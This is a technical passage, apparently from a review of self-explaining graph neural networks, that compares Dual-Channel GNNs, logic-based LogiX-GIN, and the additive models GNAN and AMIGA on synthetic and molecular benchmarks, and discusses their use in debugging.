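The function aggr is a small logic-explained network, a type of neural network designed so that people can see which inputs it relies on. Its first layer gives each input a relevance score, and training penalises irrelevant inputs. Its inputs are the outputs of the two channels, so the scores show how much the model relies on each channel.

These outputs can contain more information than a yes or no. Suppose the rule channel should indicate only whether a graph has at least two red nodes. If it returns 0.61 for two red nodes and 0.79 for three, the next network can use the difference to infer the number of red nodes and apply a different rule. The user would still read "at least two red nodes", but the model would no longer follow that rule, a problem researchers call leakage.

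Azzolin and colleagues reduce leakage by temperature annealing. They replace σ(z) with σ(z/τ) and lower the temperature τ steadily from 1 to 0.3 during training. As τ falls, z/τ moves away from zero, so the output gets closer to 0 or 1. The change is gradual, so corrections can still pass back through both channels.

An example from TopoFeature, one of their synthetic datasets, shows how the parts work together. A graph is positive if it contains a cycle and at least two red nodes. Take a graph with a cycle, three red nodes and 17 uncoloured ones. In one trained model, the rule channel had a weight of 0.89 for red nodes, −0.001 for uncoloured nodes, and a constant of −1.3. It therefore computes

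0.89 × 3 − 0.001 × 17 − 1.3 ≈ 1.35.

At τ = 0.3, the rule channel returns σ(1.35/0.3) ≈ 0.99. In the subgraph channel, the extractor gives high scores to the edges of the cycle, and the classifier returns, say, 0.97. The aggregator receives both values and returns the positive label. If only one of the 20 nodes were red, the rule channel would return 0.19, and the aggregator should return the negative label even though the cycle remains.

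The user sees a highlighted cycle, a rule about red nodes and a relevance score for each channel. The rule comes from the point where the weighted sum crosses zero. Ignoring the tiny weight for uncoloured nodes, this happens at 1.3/0.89 ≈ 1.46 red nodes, so the rule is "at least two". Ignoring that weight is safe here because it would take roughly 480 uncoloured nodes to cancel out the evidence from two red ones. Across ten runs, the threshold averaged 1.23.

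Annealing does not remove leakage completely. With these weights, the rule channel still returns 0.82 for two red nodes and 0.99 for three. But it made a clear difference when Azzolin and colleagues compared seven ways of joining the channels on TopoFeature:

| How the channels join | Accuracy (%) | Average threshold for red nodes |
|---|---|---|
| the smaller of the two outputs | 96 | – |
| the product of the two outputs | 96 | – |
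| a weighted sum | 79 | 0.24 |
| an ordinary neural network | 99 | – |
| a logic-explained network | 95 | 0.17 |
| the same, with inputs rounded to 0 or 1 | 65 | 0.70 |
| the same, with annealing | 100 | 1.23 |

Without annealing, the logic-explained network was fairly accurate, but its threshold varied widely between runs and did not match the true rule. Rounding the inputs should prevent leakage, but it left the model unable to learn the task. The first two methods build in a logical "and", so they give no score for how much each channel contributes. This comparison used one dataset and one self-explaining GNN, SMGNN.

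### Which channel the models relied on

The main experiments used three synthetic datasets, each designed for a different combination of channels:

- **RedBlueNodes** contains random graphs of 10 to 100 nodes, all red or blue. A graph is positive if it has at least as many red nodes as blue ones, so the rule channel is enough.
- **TopoFeature** contains graphs of 8 to 80 nodes and should need both channels.
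- **GOODMotif** has three classes and uses the same motifs and kinds of base as Spurious-Motif. Only the subgraph channel can recognise the motif, which decides the class.

Azzolin and colleagues first trained each channel to predict the label by itself for 20 passes through the data, then trained the whole model. They repeated every experiment ten times. To check the relevance scores, they set each channel's output to zero in turn and measured accuracy again. These results come from the paper's first version.

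| Dataset | Self-explaining GNN | Accuracy (%), alone → with rule channel | Relevance of subgraph, rule | Accuracy without subgraph channel | Accuracy without rule channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes | GSAT | 99 → 100 | 0.02, 0.98 | 100 | 50 |
| RedBlueNodes | SMGNN | 99 → 100 | 0.05, 0.95 | 99 | 50 |
| TopoFeature | GSAT | 99 → 100 | 0.47, 0.53 | 50 | 60 |
| TopoFeature | SMGNN | 95 → 100 | 0.31, 0.69 | 50 | 50 |
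| GOODMotif | GSAT | 93 → 93 | 0.99, under 0.01 | 34 | 93 |
| GOODMotif | SMGNN | 93 → 93 | 0.99, under 0.01 | 34 | 93 |

The scores match the design of the datasets, and the ablations support them. Removing a channel with a score near zero changed nothing, while removing one that the model relied on reduced accuracy to about chance (50% for two labels and 33% for three). On RedBlueNodes, the weights also gave the correct rule.

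In the GSAT result on TopoFeature, accuracy without the rule channel averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 20. Exactly these figures would result if eight runs fell to 50% and two stayed at 100%. If so, the subgraph channel in those two runs had learned to count red nodes as well as find the cycle. This would not be surprising, since GSAT alone had already reached 99% on the task.

The rule channel also made some subgraphs clearer. On TopoFeature, once the rule channel counted the red nodes, SMGNN highlighted fewer edges outside the cycle and gave them lower scores. To check whether the explanations had become more faithful, Azzolin and colleagues divided the faithfulness of a randomly shuffled explanation by that of the real one. A ratio of 1 means the real explanation is no better than a shuffled one, and lower is better. For SMGNN, the ratio fell from 0.65 to 0.04. For GSAT, it fell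 only from 0.42 to 0.39, and the result depended heavily on how many edges the test deleted.

On GOODMotif, SMGNN's ratio was 1.00 both with and without the rule channel, meaning its explanations were no more faithful than shuffled ones, even though it classified 93% of the graphs correctly. The model didn't use the rule channel, so adding it could not fix the subgraph channel.

### Larger graphs and unfamiliar structures

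If a model has learned the true rule, it should still work when irrelevant aspects of the data change. For RedBlueNodes and TopoFeature, one test used graphs of up to 250 nodes, and the other generated the random edges by a different method. For GOODMotif, both tests used bases distributed differently from those in training. The table shows accuracy in percent and includes GIN, a plain GNN without an extractor.

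| Test | GIN | GSAT, alone → with rule channel | SMGNN, alone → with rule channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes, larger graphs | 94 | 98 → 100 | 97 → 99 |
| RedBlueNodes, different edges | 87 | 98 → 100 | 85 → 100 |
| TopoFeature, larger graphs | 61 | 81 → 87 | 55 → 93 |
| TopoFeature, different edges | 61 | 87 → 86 | 75 → 98 |
| GOODMotif, first shift | 63 | 67 → 72 | 65 → 82 |
| GOODMotif, second shift | 64 | 57 → 49 | 62 → 43 |

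The rule channel helped SMGNN most. On larger TopoFeature graphs, SMGNN alone scored 55%, barely better than chance, but it reached 93% with the rule channel. It also gained 15 points on RedBlueNodes with different edges, possibly because the linear channel does not use edges and so cannot learn the vote weighted by number of neighbours that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues described.

Azzolin and colleagues call the gains on RedBlueNodes and TopoFeature substantial in seven of eight cases, but only three are large, all for SMGNN. GSAT gained two points on each RedBlueNodes test and six on larger TopoFeature graphs, where its accuracy varied by 13 points between runs.

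On the second GOODMotif shift, adding the rule channel lowered accuracy by 8 points for GSAT and 19 for SMGNN. Azzolin and colleagues attribute the mixed GOODMotif results to the instability of models trained without any method for handling shifted data. Results on this benchmark do vary a lot between runs. On the *Leaderboard* for GOOD, the collection that includes GOODMotif, standard training averages 63.8% on unfamiliar bases, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points over ten runs.

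But SMGNN's accuracy on the second shift varied between runs by only about six points without the rule channel and four with it, so the fall from 62% to 43% is unlikely to be chance. The rule is also an unlikely cause, since the rule channel had almost no relevance on GOODMotif. The separate early training or the new aggregator may have changed what the subgraph channel learned. For the same reasons, SMGNN's 17-point gain on the first shift is not evidence that the rule helped.

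### Small gains on real data

On five real datasets, the two-channel models did about as well as the self-explaining GNNs alone. The table shows accuracy for all but two datasets. For AIDS it shows F1, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, and for the blood–brain barrier data it shows AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive graphs above negative ones.

| Dataset | GIN | GISST | GSAT | SMGNN | Channel used |
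|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 96 | 97 → 99 | 97 → 99 | 97 → 99 | mostly the rule |
| Mutagenic molecules | 81 | 78 → 79 | 79 → 79 | 79 → 80 | subgraph |
| Blood–brain barrier | 68 | 66 → 65 | 66 → 65 | 66 → 65 | almost always the subgraph |
| Film reviews | 88 | 85 → 87 | 86 → 87 | 86 → 87 | mostly the rule |
| Handwritten digits | 92 | 91 → 91 | 94 → 94 | 92 → 93 | subgraph |

No gain exceeds two points, which is about the variation between runs. A linear model of summed features was enough for the AIDS and film review datasets. A subgraph explanation for those datasets may suggest that the connections matter, even though a model can do equally well without them.

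The channel a model relied on sometimes varied between runs. With GISST, different runs on AIDS and the film reviews relied on different channels without losing accuracy. With SMGNN on AIDS, nine of ten runs used the rule and one used the subgraph. If both channels can solve the task, training does not strongly favor the rule, so whether a user receives a readable rule can depend on the random seed. On the blood–brain barrier data, one run in ten combined both channels and performed worse.

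Relying on the rule channel doesn't guarantee a simple rule either. On AIDS, the linear model gave many features noticeable weights. Azzolin and colleagues obtained a short rule, a limit on the number of atoms, only after adding a constant feature of 1 to every node and penalising the weights more heavily. The model could already compute the number of atoms from the original features by summing the counts for every element, but this required equal weights on all of them.

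### What a weighted sum cannot express

The linear channel gives the same output for any two graphs with the same feature totals. Suppose four nodes with identical features form two separate edges in one graph, while in a second graph three of them form a path and the fourth is isolated. The isolation rule labels the first graph positive and the second negative, but their feature totals are the same, so no choice of weights lets the channel express the rule.

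Adding each node's number of neighbours as a feature would make the edge rule expressible, as "the total is at least 1". It would not make the isolation rule expressible, because the numbers add up to four in both graphs. That rule would need a feature that marks isolated nodes, and someone would have to know that isolated nodes matter before adding it.

Without such features, the rule channel is of no use for either rule, and the original ambiguity remains.

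The channel also cannot express other structural rules, including "the graph is connected" and "every red node has a blue neighbour". It cannot count within a motif, as in "a ring of five nodes with more blue than red nodes in the ring", because the sum covers the whole graph. It also cannot express some simple counts. "Between five and ten blue nodes" needs two thresholds, but the channel has only one weighted sum for each label.

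The subgraph channel keeps its other weaknesses. Tai and colleagues found that redundant edges make explanations differ between training runs, and adding a second channel does not remove redundancy within the motif part of a task. The losses still permit the signalling that Azzolin and colleagues identified in 2026. On TopoFeature, for example, the extractor could detect the cycle and highlight an unrelated node as a code for "cycle present". Because the rule about red nodes would still be correct, the user might be more likely to trust the misleading subgraph beside it.

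Azzolin and colleagues present the linear model as a baseline and suggest replacing it with a method that extracts logical rules. A rule-based channel could express "no node is isolated" directly. They note that existing methods for turning a trained GNN into a logical classifier produce understandable rules only on simple datasets. *On Logic-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also pursues logical rules, on the grounds that highlighting nodes or motifs often does not show how they contribute to the prediction.

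## Replacing the subgraph with logical rules or additive contributions

The Dual-Channel GNNs of Azzolin and colleagues can express a rule about totals, but they still need a subgraph to explain anything that involves connections. Two other families of models explain their predictions without a subgraph. In one, every layer of the network translates into a logical rule. In the other, the prediction is a sum of contributions that a user can inspect one by one. Neither family has an extractor, so neither can produce a degenerate explanation by highlighting an irrelevant node as a code for the label.

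### Layers that translate into rules

*On Logic-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* introduced LogiX-GIN, a network in which each node has a list of properties that are either true (1) or false (0), such as "is a carbon atom". Palumbo, Ragno and colleagues describe its layers in *LogiX-Me*, a 2026 paper on a successor model. Each layer computes new properties in three steps:

1. For every property, each node counts how many of its neighbours have it.
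2. A step function turns the count into a new true-or-false value, which is true if the count falls within a learned range, such as two to four.
3. A logic unit adds up these values, each multiplied by a weight, and returns "true" if the sum exceeds a threshold.

The third step is readable because the weights cannot be negative. Ragno, in the slides *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, gives this example of a unit:

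y = σ(5x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 2.5).

The output exceeds 0.5 when the weighted inputs add up to more than 2.5. The first input is enough by itself, and so are the second and third together, but neither the second nor the third is enough alone. The unit therefore computes x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃). If x₁ stands for a co-signer, x₂ for a job and x₃ for savings, this is the lender's rule from the section on prime implicants. The minimal sets of inputs that activate a unit are its prime implicants.

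Non-negative weights cannot express "not", so LogiX-GIN also passes the negation of every property to the next layer. To predict a graph's label, LogiX-Me takes the sum, mean and maximum of each property over all nodes and feeds them to a final logic unit.

The rule matches the network only if the outputs are close to 0 or 1. In Ragno's example, an applicant with a job and nothing else gets σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38, which counts as false under the rule. If the next layer received 0.38 from each of three neighbours, the sum would be 1.13, slightly more than it would get from one neighbour for which the rule is true. Temperature annealing reduces the same kind of leakage in Dual-Channel GNNs. LogiX-Me relies on steep sigmoids to keep the outputs near 0 and 1.

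### What the rules can say

The rules belong to graded modal logic, which describes a node by its own properties and by how many of its neighbours satisfy a condition. For example, "x is blue and has no red neighbour" is

Blue(x) ∧ ¬∃≥1 y ( E(x, y) ∧ Red(y) ).

This lets a user tell the edge rule from the isolation rule by reading the formulas, without comparing any graphs. The edge rule requires that "has a neighbour" be true of at least one node, and the isolation rule requires that "has no neighbour" be true of none.

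Majorities are harder to express because graph-level rules set thresholds on one pooled value at a time, as in "sum(h₁) > 2 and max(h₂) > 0.5", Ragno's example from a related post-hoc method. If all nodes are red or blue, "the mean of Blue exceeds 0.5" expresses a blue majority. If there are other colours, separate thresholds for blue and red can't in general determine which of the two is more common.

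LogiX-GIN also ignores edge features, so it cannot distinguish a single bond from a double one. LogiX-Me adds conditions on edges to address this. Both models use message passing and share its limits.

The learned ranges repeat at regular intervals because the step function is periodic. A unit that accepts counts from 1.5 to 4.5 also accepts counts from 7.5 to 10.5, so "two to four neighbours" means "two to four, or eight to ten, and so on". This does no harm in molecules, whose atoms seldom have that many bonds, but it could matter in a social network.

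### Long formulas and their accuracy

On Mutag, Palumbo and colleagues report that LogiX-GIN typically produces rules like this one:

∃≥1 y ( E(x, y) ∧ C(y) ∧ ∃≥1 z ( E(y, z) ∧ N(z) ∧ ∃≥2 w ( E(z, w) ∧ O(w) ) ) ).

In words, x is next to a carbon, which is next to a nitrogen, which is next to at least two oxygens. A chemist would recognise this as an NO₂ group attached to a carbon. Three nested conditions are manageable, but each layer's rules are built from those of the layer below. If every rule uses three properties from the layer below, a fifth-layer rule expands to 3⁵ = 243 input properties.

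A single unit can also have a very long rule. If it has 20 inputs of equal weight and needs any ten of them, it has 184,756 prime implicants. "At least ten of these 20" would be much shorter, but a formula made of "and" and "or" has to list every combination of ten.

Palumbo and colleagues pruned small weights from LogiX-Me after training to shorten its rules. They found that its rules were slightly longer on average than LogiX-GIN's, but that LogiX-Me needed less depth to reach its best accuracy.

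The rules can also be uninformative. *Beyond Message Passing* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that LogiX-GIN's rules for the Mutagenicity and blood–brain barrier datasets used patterns such as generic nitrogen backbones and benzene rings, which do little to separate the classes.

LogiX-GIN is also slow to train. Gradients shrink as they pass back through its many sigmoids, so its designers first train an ordinary five-layer network, then teach the logic network to imitate it layer by layer, and finally train the logic network on the labels. In tests by Geng and colleagues, LogiX-GIN took about 4.4 hours on NCI1, a set of molecules, while GIN, a plain GNN, took 20 minutes.

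The loss of accuracy is usually moderate. Palumbo and colleagues compared LogiX-GIN with an unconstrained network on 11 tasks and found that it did worse on seven, by 1.8 points on NCI1 (78.4% against 80.2%) and by nine or ten points on a social network dataset and a synthetic one. It did better on two tasks, including Mutag. Geng and colleagues measured a larger gap on NCI1 (77.6% for LogiX-GIN against 81.2% for GIN).

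SymGraph has no neural network. It groups nodes by the structure and features of their surroundings, counts the nodes in each group, and classifies the graph from those counts. On NCI1, a single decision tree, which a person can read as a rule, reached 76.8% accuracy. A forest reached 84.7%, more than GIN, but it shows users only which patterns matter most. SymGraph's gain in accuracy over LogiX-GIN on this dataset therefore came from the forest, which is harder to read than the single tree.

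Other methods keep an ordinary GNN. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues) extracts rules from a trained network by grouping nodes with similar surroundings and internal vectors, so the rules approximate the network instead of replacing it. Graph concept bottlenecks put the readable stage inside the model. *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a GNN to score selected neighbourhood patterns, which serve as the concepts, and a sparse linear layer turns the scores into a label. *Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues, 2026) learns concepts for nodes, subgraphs and whole graphs.

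### A prediction as a sum of curves

Additive models explain with numbers. In a generalised additive model, the prediction is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, so a user can plot every function and see its whole effect. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024) extended this idea to graphs in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*. Their model, the Graph Neural Additive Network (GNAN), computes one number for each node i and feature k:

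h_ik = Σ_j ρ(1/(1 + d_ij)) · f_k(x_jk) / n_i(d_ij).

The sum covers every node j in the graph. The distance d_ij is the number of edges on the shortest path between i and j, or infinity if there is no path. The number of nodes at distance d from i is n_i(d). The model learns one function f_k for each feature and one function ρ for distance. The input to ρ is 1 for node i itself, 1/2 for its neighbours and 0 for nodes with no path to i. The graph's score is the sum of all h_ik, and a sigmoid turns the score into a probability.

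GNAN can compute the majority rule by setting ρ to 1 for the node itself and 0 for everything else, and f to 1 for blue and −1 for red. It can also express several rules that minimal explanations could not convey. In the next table, f = 1 for every node and ρ = 0 at all distances not shown.

| Rule | ρ for the node itself | ρ for neighbours | ρ for unreachable nodes | Graph's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
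| the graph has an edge | 0 | 1 | 0 | number of nodes with a neighbour |
| no node is isolated | −1 | 1 | 0 | minus the number of isolated nodes |
| the graph is connected | 0 | 0 | −1 | minus the number of nodes that cannot reach every other node |

Under the first rule, the label is positive if the score is above zero; under the other two, it is positive if the score equals zero. The edge rule and the isolation rule give different curves for ρ, so a user could tell from the plot which rule the model follows. An ordinary message-passing GNN cannot compute the third rule.

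However, the curves take some work to read. A user has to realise that −1 for the node itself cancels +1 for its neighbours, whereas the sentence "no node is isolated" needs no such interpretation.

The complete GNAN for Mutagenicity consists of a curve for distance, one value for each of 14 elements, and a constant. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues present it in a single figure, which shows that distant atoms have less influence than near ones.

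### Three faults of GNAN

Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) identified three problems with GNAN in *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions*.

The node score attributed to GNAN adds up what a node receives from every node in the graph, so it can be nonzero even when the node's own features contribute nothing. Suppose u and v are neighbours, u's features contribute 1 and v's contribute 0, and the distance weight ρ is 1 for the node itself and 0.5 for a neighbour. Then u scores 1 and v scores 0.5, all of which comes from u's features.

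Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also give a formula for the same model that scores each node by adding up what it sends to the others. Under this formula, u scores 1.5 and v scores 0, and the total is unchanged. A user therefore needs to know which of the two scores a highlighted molecule shows.

Distances between nodes can miss differences in graph structure. K₃,₃ and the triangular prism both have six nodes. In K₃,₃, the nodes form two groups of three, and every node is linked to all three nodes in the other group. The prism consists of two triangles joined by three edges. In both graphs, each node has three neighbours and two nodes at distance 2. If all the nodes have the same features, GNAN therefore gives both graphs the same score whatever functions it learns, even though only the prism contains triangles.

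**Mixed effects.** GNAN multiplies a function of the features by a function of distance. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues use the example f(x) = 3 + x and ρ(u) = 2 + u, whose product is

6 + 2x + 3u + xu.

The product contains a constant, an effect of the feature, an effect of distance and a joint effect, but the two curves do not show them separately. The scale and sign of the curves are also arbitrary, because doubling f and halving ρ, or reversing the sign of both, leaves every prediction unchanged. An element that seems to raise the risk of mutation in one trained model could therefore seem to lower it in another that makes the same predictions. A heatmap of the products, which Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also plot, avoids this problem but still mixes the effects.

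### Separate channels for features and motifs

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues propose a replacement called AMIGA (Attribute-Motif Interaction Graph Additive model), which uses motifs instead of distances. Before training, a program counts all 29 connected shapes of three to five nodes in the training graphs and in 500 randomly rewired copies in which each node keeps its number of neighbours. It then selects as motifs the shapes that are significantly more common in the real graphs. This produced four motifs for Mutagenicity, seven for NCI1 and 21 for PROTEINS. The motifs are shapes without element labels.

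Each node v then has its features x_v and a list c_v of how often it takes part in each motif, on a rescaled logarithmic scale. Its contribution has three parts, or channels:

z_v = F(x_v) + S(c_v) + A(x_v) · B(c_v).

F is the feature channel, S is the structural channel, and A · B is the interaction between them. F and A are sums of one function per feature, while S and B are sums of one function per motif. The graph's score is a constant β₀ plus the sum of the node contributions z_v. Each z_v depends only on that node's own features and motifs, so a node is not credited for a neighbour's contribution.

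For one molecule from the Mutagenicity dataset, the user sees total contributions of −0.70 from the features, 0.12 from the motifs and −2.25 from the interactions. A positive score means "not mutagenic". Adding β₀ = 0.67 gives a score of −2.16, or about a 90% probability that the molecule is mutagenic. Most of the interaction total comes from three bromine atoms, each of which contributes −0.64 through its participation in one motif. The three totals and β₀ add up exactly to the model's score, so they leave out nothing that affected the prediction.

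### Which parts of the sum are unique

The formula for z_v does not uniquely determine the three channels, since adding 1 to F and subtracting 1 from S leaves every prediction unchanged. AMIGA prevents this by centring each function, or subtracting a constant so that its average is zero. It averages within each training graph first and then across graphs, so that large and small graphs count equally.

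The product (3 + x)(2 + u) shows the effect. Suppose x averages 1 and u averages 2 in the training data. Centring splits the product into

16 + 4(x − 1) + 4(u − 2) + (x − 1)(u − 2).

This equals 6 + 2x + 3u + xu, but its feature, structure and interaction terms each average zero, so the constant 16 is the average of the whole expression.

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues prove that any function g of a node's features and motif counts has exactly one such decomposition:

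g(x, c) = g₀ + g_X(x) + g_C(c) + g_XC(x, c).

Here g_X and g_C must each have mean zero, and g_XC must average to zero over x for every c and over c for every x. The constant g₀ is the overall mean of g, g_X(x) is the mean of g over all c, minus g₀, and g_C(c) is the mean of g over all x, minus g₀. Subtracting these three terms from g gives g_XC.

To prove uniqueness, suppose there are two decompositions. The four differences between their corresponding terms add up to zero everywhere. Because of the zero averages, the mean square of this sum equals the sum of the four mean squares. Each mean square must therefore be zero, so the two decompositions are the same.

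The split depends on the reference data, since different training graphs would give the same function different averages and channels. The averages also treat features and motif counts as independent, so they include combinations that never occur in the data. Suppose every carbon atom in the training graphs lies in a triangle and no other atom does. One model may base its predictions on carbon and another on the triangle, and both would make the same predictions on all those graphs. Each model has a unique decomposition, but the two decompositions differ because the models give different outputs for a nitrogen atom in a triangle, which does not occur in the training graphs.

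The explanation is still ambiguous within a channel, because the theorem fixes A · B as a whole but not the terms for individual pairs of features and motifs. Suppose two motifs have the same count at every node. The −0.64 for bromine could then come entirely from the first motif, or −0.32 could come from each, without changing any prediction. The training penalty on the average size of the functions is also the same for both versions. A chemist trying to find out which motif makes bromine harmful could therefore get a different answer from each version.

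The finer terms fail implementation invariance, the requirement that networks with identical outputs get identical explanations, because one set of predictions can have several explanations. Minimal explanations have the reverse problem, since one explanation can fit two models that follow different rules.

### Tests of AMIGA

The first test used 2,000 random 12-node graphs whose targets came from a known formula. The formula combined a sine curve for one feature, an effect of three-node paths, and an interaction between a second feature and triangles. AMIGA, trained only on the total for each graph, recovered the three channels with typical errors of 0.088, 0.037 and 0.065, for effects that can reach about 3. The conditions were favourable because the features were independent of the graph structure and the model was given the two motifs to use.

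Two synthetic tasks then tested whether the explanations find planted five-node motifs called "houses". In BA-Reg 1 the target is the sum of the node features inside the houses, and in BA-Reg 2 it is the number of houses. The explanation score measures how well a model ranks house nodes above the rest, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance.

| Method | BA-Reg 1 | BA-Reg 2 |
|---|---|---|
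| AMIGA | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GNAN | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| GNNExplainer, applied to GIN | 0.94 | 0.72 |

The tasks suit AMIGA well because its motif search covers all connected shapes of up to five nodes. GNAN also predicted both targets badly, so its low scores may reflect a failure to learn to use the houses rather than a poor explanation of what it did learn.

Removing AMIGA's interaction channel had the expected effect on both datasets. Its average error on BA-Reg 1 rose from 4 to 462. On BA-Reg 2, where node features are irrelevant, the model with only features and motifs did almost as well as the full model.

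Prediction results on other datasets were more mixed. The classification rows below show AUC (higher is better), and the last four rows show average error (lower is better).

| Dataset | GIN | GNAN | AMIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.868 | 0.751 | 0.828 |
| NCI1 | 0.868 | 0.651 | 0.768 |
| PROTEINS | 0.811 | 0.821 | 0.733 |
| PTC-MR (carcinogenicity) | 0.518 | 0.501 | 0.574 |
| Crippen (solubility in fat) | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
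| QM9-α (polarisability) | 0.44 | 2.66 | 3.35 |
| QM9-HOMO (orbital energy) | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| QM9-μ (dipole moment) | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

AMIGA beat GNAN on eight of ten datasets, counting the two synthetic tasks. It was well behind GIN on NCI1 and on all four regression tasks in the table.

Centring may explain the two exceptions, PROTEINS and QM9-α, although Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues do not test this. Because AMIGA's channels average zero, it cannot add the same amount for every node, so it has no direct way to make the score grow with the size of the graph. GNAN can do this, and polarisability, the target in QM9-α, generally increases with the number of atoms in a molecule.

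The same restriction affects majority rules. Suppose colour is the only useful information and an average training graph is 60% blue. Centring then requires 0.6 · f(blue) + 0.4 · f(red) = 0, which holds for f(blue) = 2 and f(red) = −3. Apart from the constant β₀, these are the weights for "at least 60% of the nodes are blue". AMIGA could not learn "more blue than red" exactly from these graphs, even if every label followed that rule.

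### Comparing rules with sums

Each form misses some differences that another can express. The table shows which models can give different scores to the two graphs in each row, assuming that AMIGA's motifs include the triangle. Only the graphs in the last row have node features.

| Two graphs | LogiX-GIN | GNAN | AMIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ring of six nodes; two triangles | no | yes | yes |
| K₃,₃; a triangular prism | no | no | yes |
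| two separate edges; four isolated nodes | yes | yes | no |
| a ring of alternating red and blue nodes; a ring of three red nodes followed by three blue | yes | no | no |

AMIGA fails in the third row because its smallest motif has three nodes, so without extra features it cannot compute either the edge rule or the isolation rule.

The last row matters most for chemistry. In both additive models, a node's contribution depends on its own features and the shape of the graph around it, but not on its neighbours' features. A nitrogen atom therefore contributes the same amount whether its neighbours are oxygens or carbons, as long as the shape is the same. Neither model can express the condition that a nitrogen is bonded to two oxygens, which LogiX-GIN's rule for Mutag includes. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that richer motifs and interactions could help close the gap with black-box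 GNNs.

A LogiX-GIN rule gets longer with more layers and more inputs per unit. An additive model gets longer with more features and, in AMIGA's case, more motifs. AMIGA needs ten functions for Mutagenicity and 46 for PROTEINS. GNAN has about 1,500 feature curves for PubMed, a set of diabetes papers with 500 word features and three classes. Unlike a prime implicant of the majority rule, these descriptions of a whole model don't grow with the size of the input graph. But an additive explanation of one prediction still lists a contribution for every node.

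The loss in accuracy is hardest to estimate for GNAN. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues reported that it reached 76.9% on NCI1, against 80.0% for GIN, and had slightly lower errors on three QM9 targets than all the black-box GNNs they tested. In the later comparison by Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues, GIN had much lower errors than GNAN on the same three targets. Geng and colleagues measured only 52.1% for GNAN on NCI1, close to chance, and 23.5% on the blood–brain barrier data. The second result did not vary between runs, which suggests that the model gave every molecule the same label, so both figures probably reflect failed training and not the limits of additive models. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues did not test LogiX-GIN, partly because it handles only classification, so its accuracy and AMIGA's were assessed in different experiments with different measures.

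## Use in debugging and scientific discovery

A developer debugging a model needs to know whether it relies on something it shouldn't, such as an artifact of data collection or an applicant's sex. A scientist learning from a model needs a hypothesis that holds beyond it, such as "compounds with this core kill bacteria". An explanation can therefore meet one need but not the other. In the earlier example of a molecule with two NO₂ groups, highlighting only one leaves out half of the model's reason, which the developer needs, but still gives the scientist a group worth testing.

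### A node count that solves a chemical benchmark

The AIDS dataset contains 2,000 molecules, and the task is to predict whether each one is active against HIV. *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks* (Pluska, Welke and colleagues, 2024) reports a rule with over 99% accuracy that uses only the size of the graph, although one would expect the answer to depend on chemistry. The rule puts molecules with more than 12 nodes in one class and the rest in the other.

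They found the rule with an iterated decision tree, which uses a trained GNN as a guide for learning yes-or-no questions:

1. For every node, a program counts how many neighbours have each property, such as being a carbon atom.
2. A decision tree learns to predict the GNN's vector for the node from these counts. Groups of its branches become new properties, and the process repeats for the next round of message passing.
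3. A final tree counts how many nodes in the whole graph have each property and predicts the label.

On the AIDS dataset, almost none of this was necessary. After the unused parts were removed, the only property left was one that every node has, so the final tree tested whether the graph had more than 12 nodes.

The rule describes the data better than it describes the GNNs. Trees trained on a GNN's outputs reached 98% to 99% accuracy, while the two GNNs reached 92%. The tree trained on GIN's outputs made the same prediction as GIN on 91% of the molecules, which is close to GIN's own accuracy. A tree trained on the true labels instead did as well as the best of the others. The experiment therefore shows that size is enough to predict the labels, but not that the GNNs relied on it.

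Azzolin and colleagues obtained nearly the same short rule from their Dual-Channel GNNs in 2025. The table shows F1 scores and the average size limit that the rule channel learned.

| Self-explaining GNN | F1, alone → with rule channel | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| GISST | 68 → 99 | at most 12.7 nodes |
| GSAT | 70 → 99 | at most 13.6 nodes |
| SMGNN | 68 → 99 | at most 13.9 nodes |

All three models reach 97 under ordinary settings, so the low scores without the rule channel come from the heavy penalties that keep the rules short. The averages also exclude the one or two runs in ten where the model did not select the rule channel.

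The limit of 13.9 for SMGNN is too high because the researchers calculated it by dividing the constant in the linear model by the weight on the number of nodes, which gives 22.2 for one of the runs. In that run, the model put a weight of −0.20 on every node and a further −0.13 to −0.20 on three of the original features. A node with one of those features therefore counts for −0.33 to −0.40, and the constant of 4.48 offsets only about 11 to 14 such nodes. The model learned roughly the same rule as in the other runs, but spread it over several weights.

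One GSAT run reached a perfect F1 score on the AIDS dataset, so Azzolin and colleagues think it probably learned to count nodes. A highlighted subgraph would not reveal this rule, because a minimal explanation can consist of arbitrary atoms. When they plotted the edges with scores of at least 0.8, they could not tell which rule the model was using. A chemist looking at those edges might well speculate about the bonds.

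The size rule gives developers a reason to suspect the dataset. Larger molecules may differ chemically from smaller ones, but a sharp cut-off at 12 atoms looks more like a result of how someone selected the compounds. Neither study investigated this. Developers could check by testing the rule on MolHIV, which Coupette and colleagues describe as a similar task with over 40,000 molecules. In their tests, models needed both the real structure and the real features to perform best on MolHIV, so size alone is unlikely to be enough there.

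### Finding out which rule a network learned

Explanations can help with debugging when the developer already has two candidate rules to compare. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) used explanations to look for inductive bias, a network's tendency to learn one kind of rule when several fit the data.

In one study, researchers trained three networks on four synthetic datasets in which a motif decides the label. Two of them, GIN and GC, are convolutional, with a separate trained layer for each round of message passing. The third, GESN, is recursive and applies the same layer repeatedly with untrained weights. All three classified every graph correctly. The researchers then applied post-hoc explainers and measured how well the explainers' scores picked out the motif.

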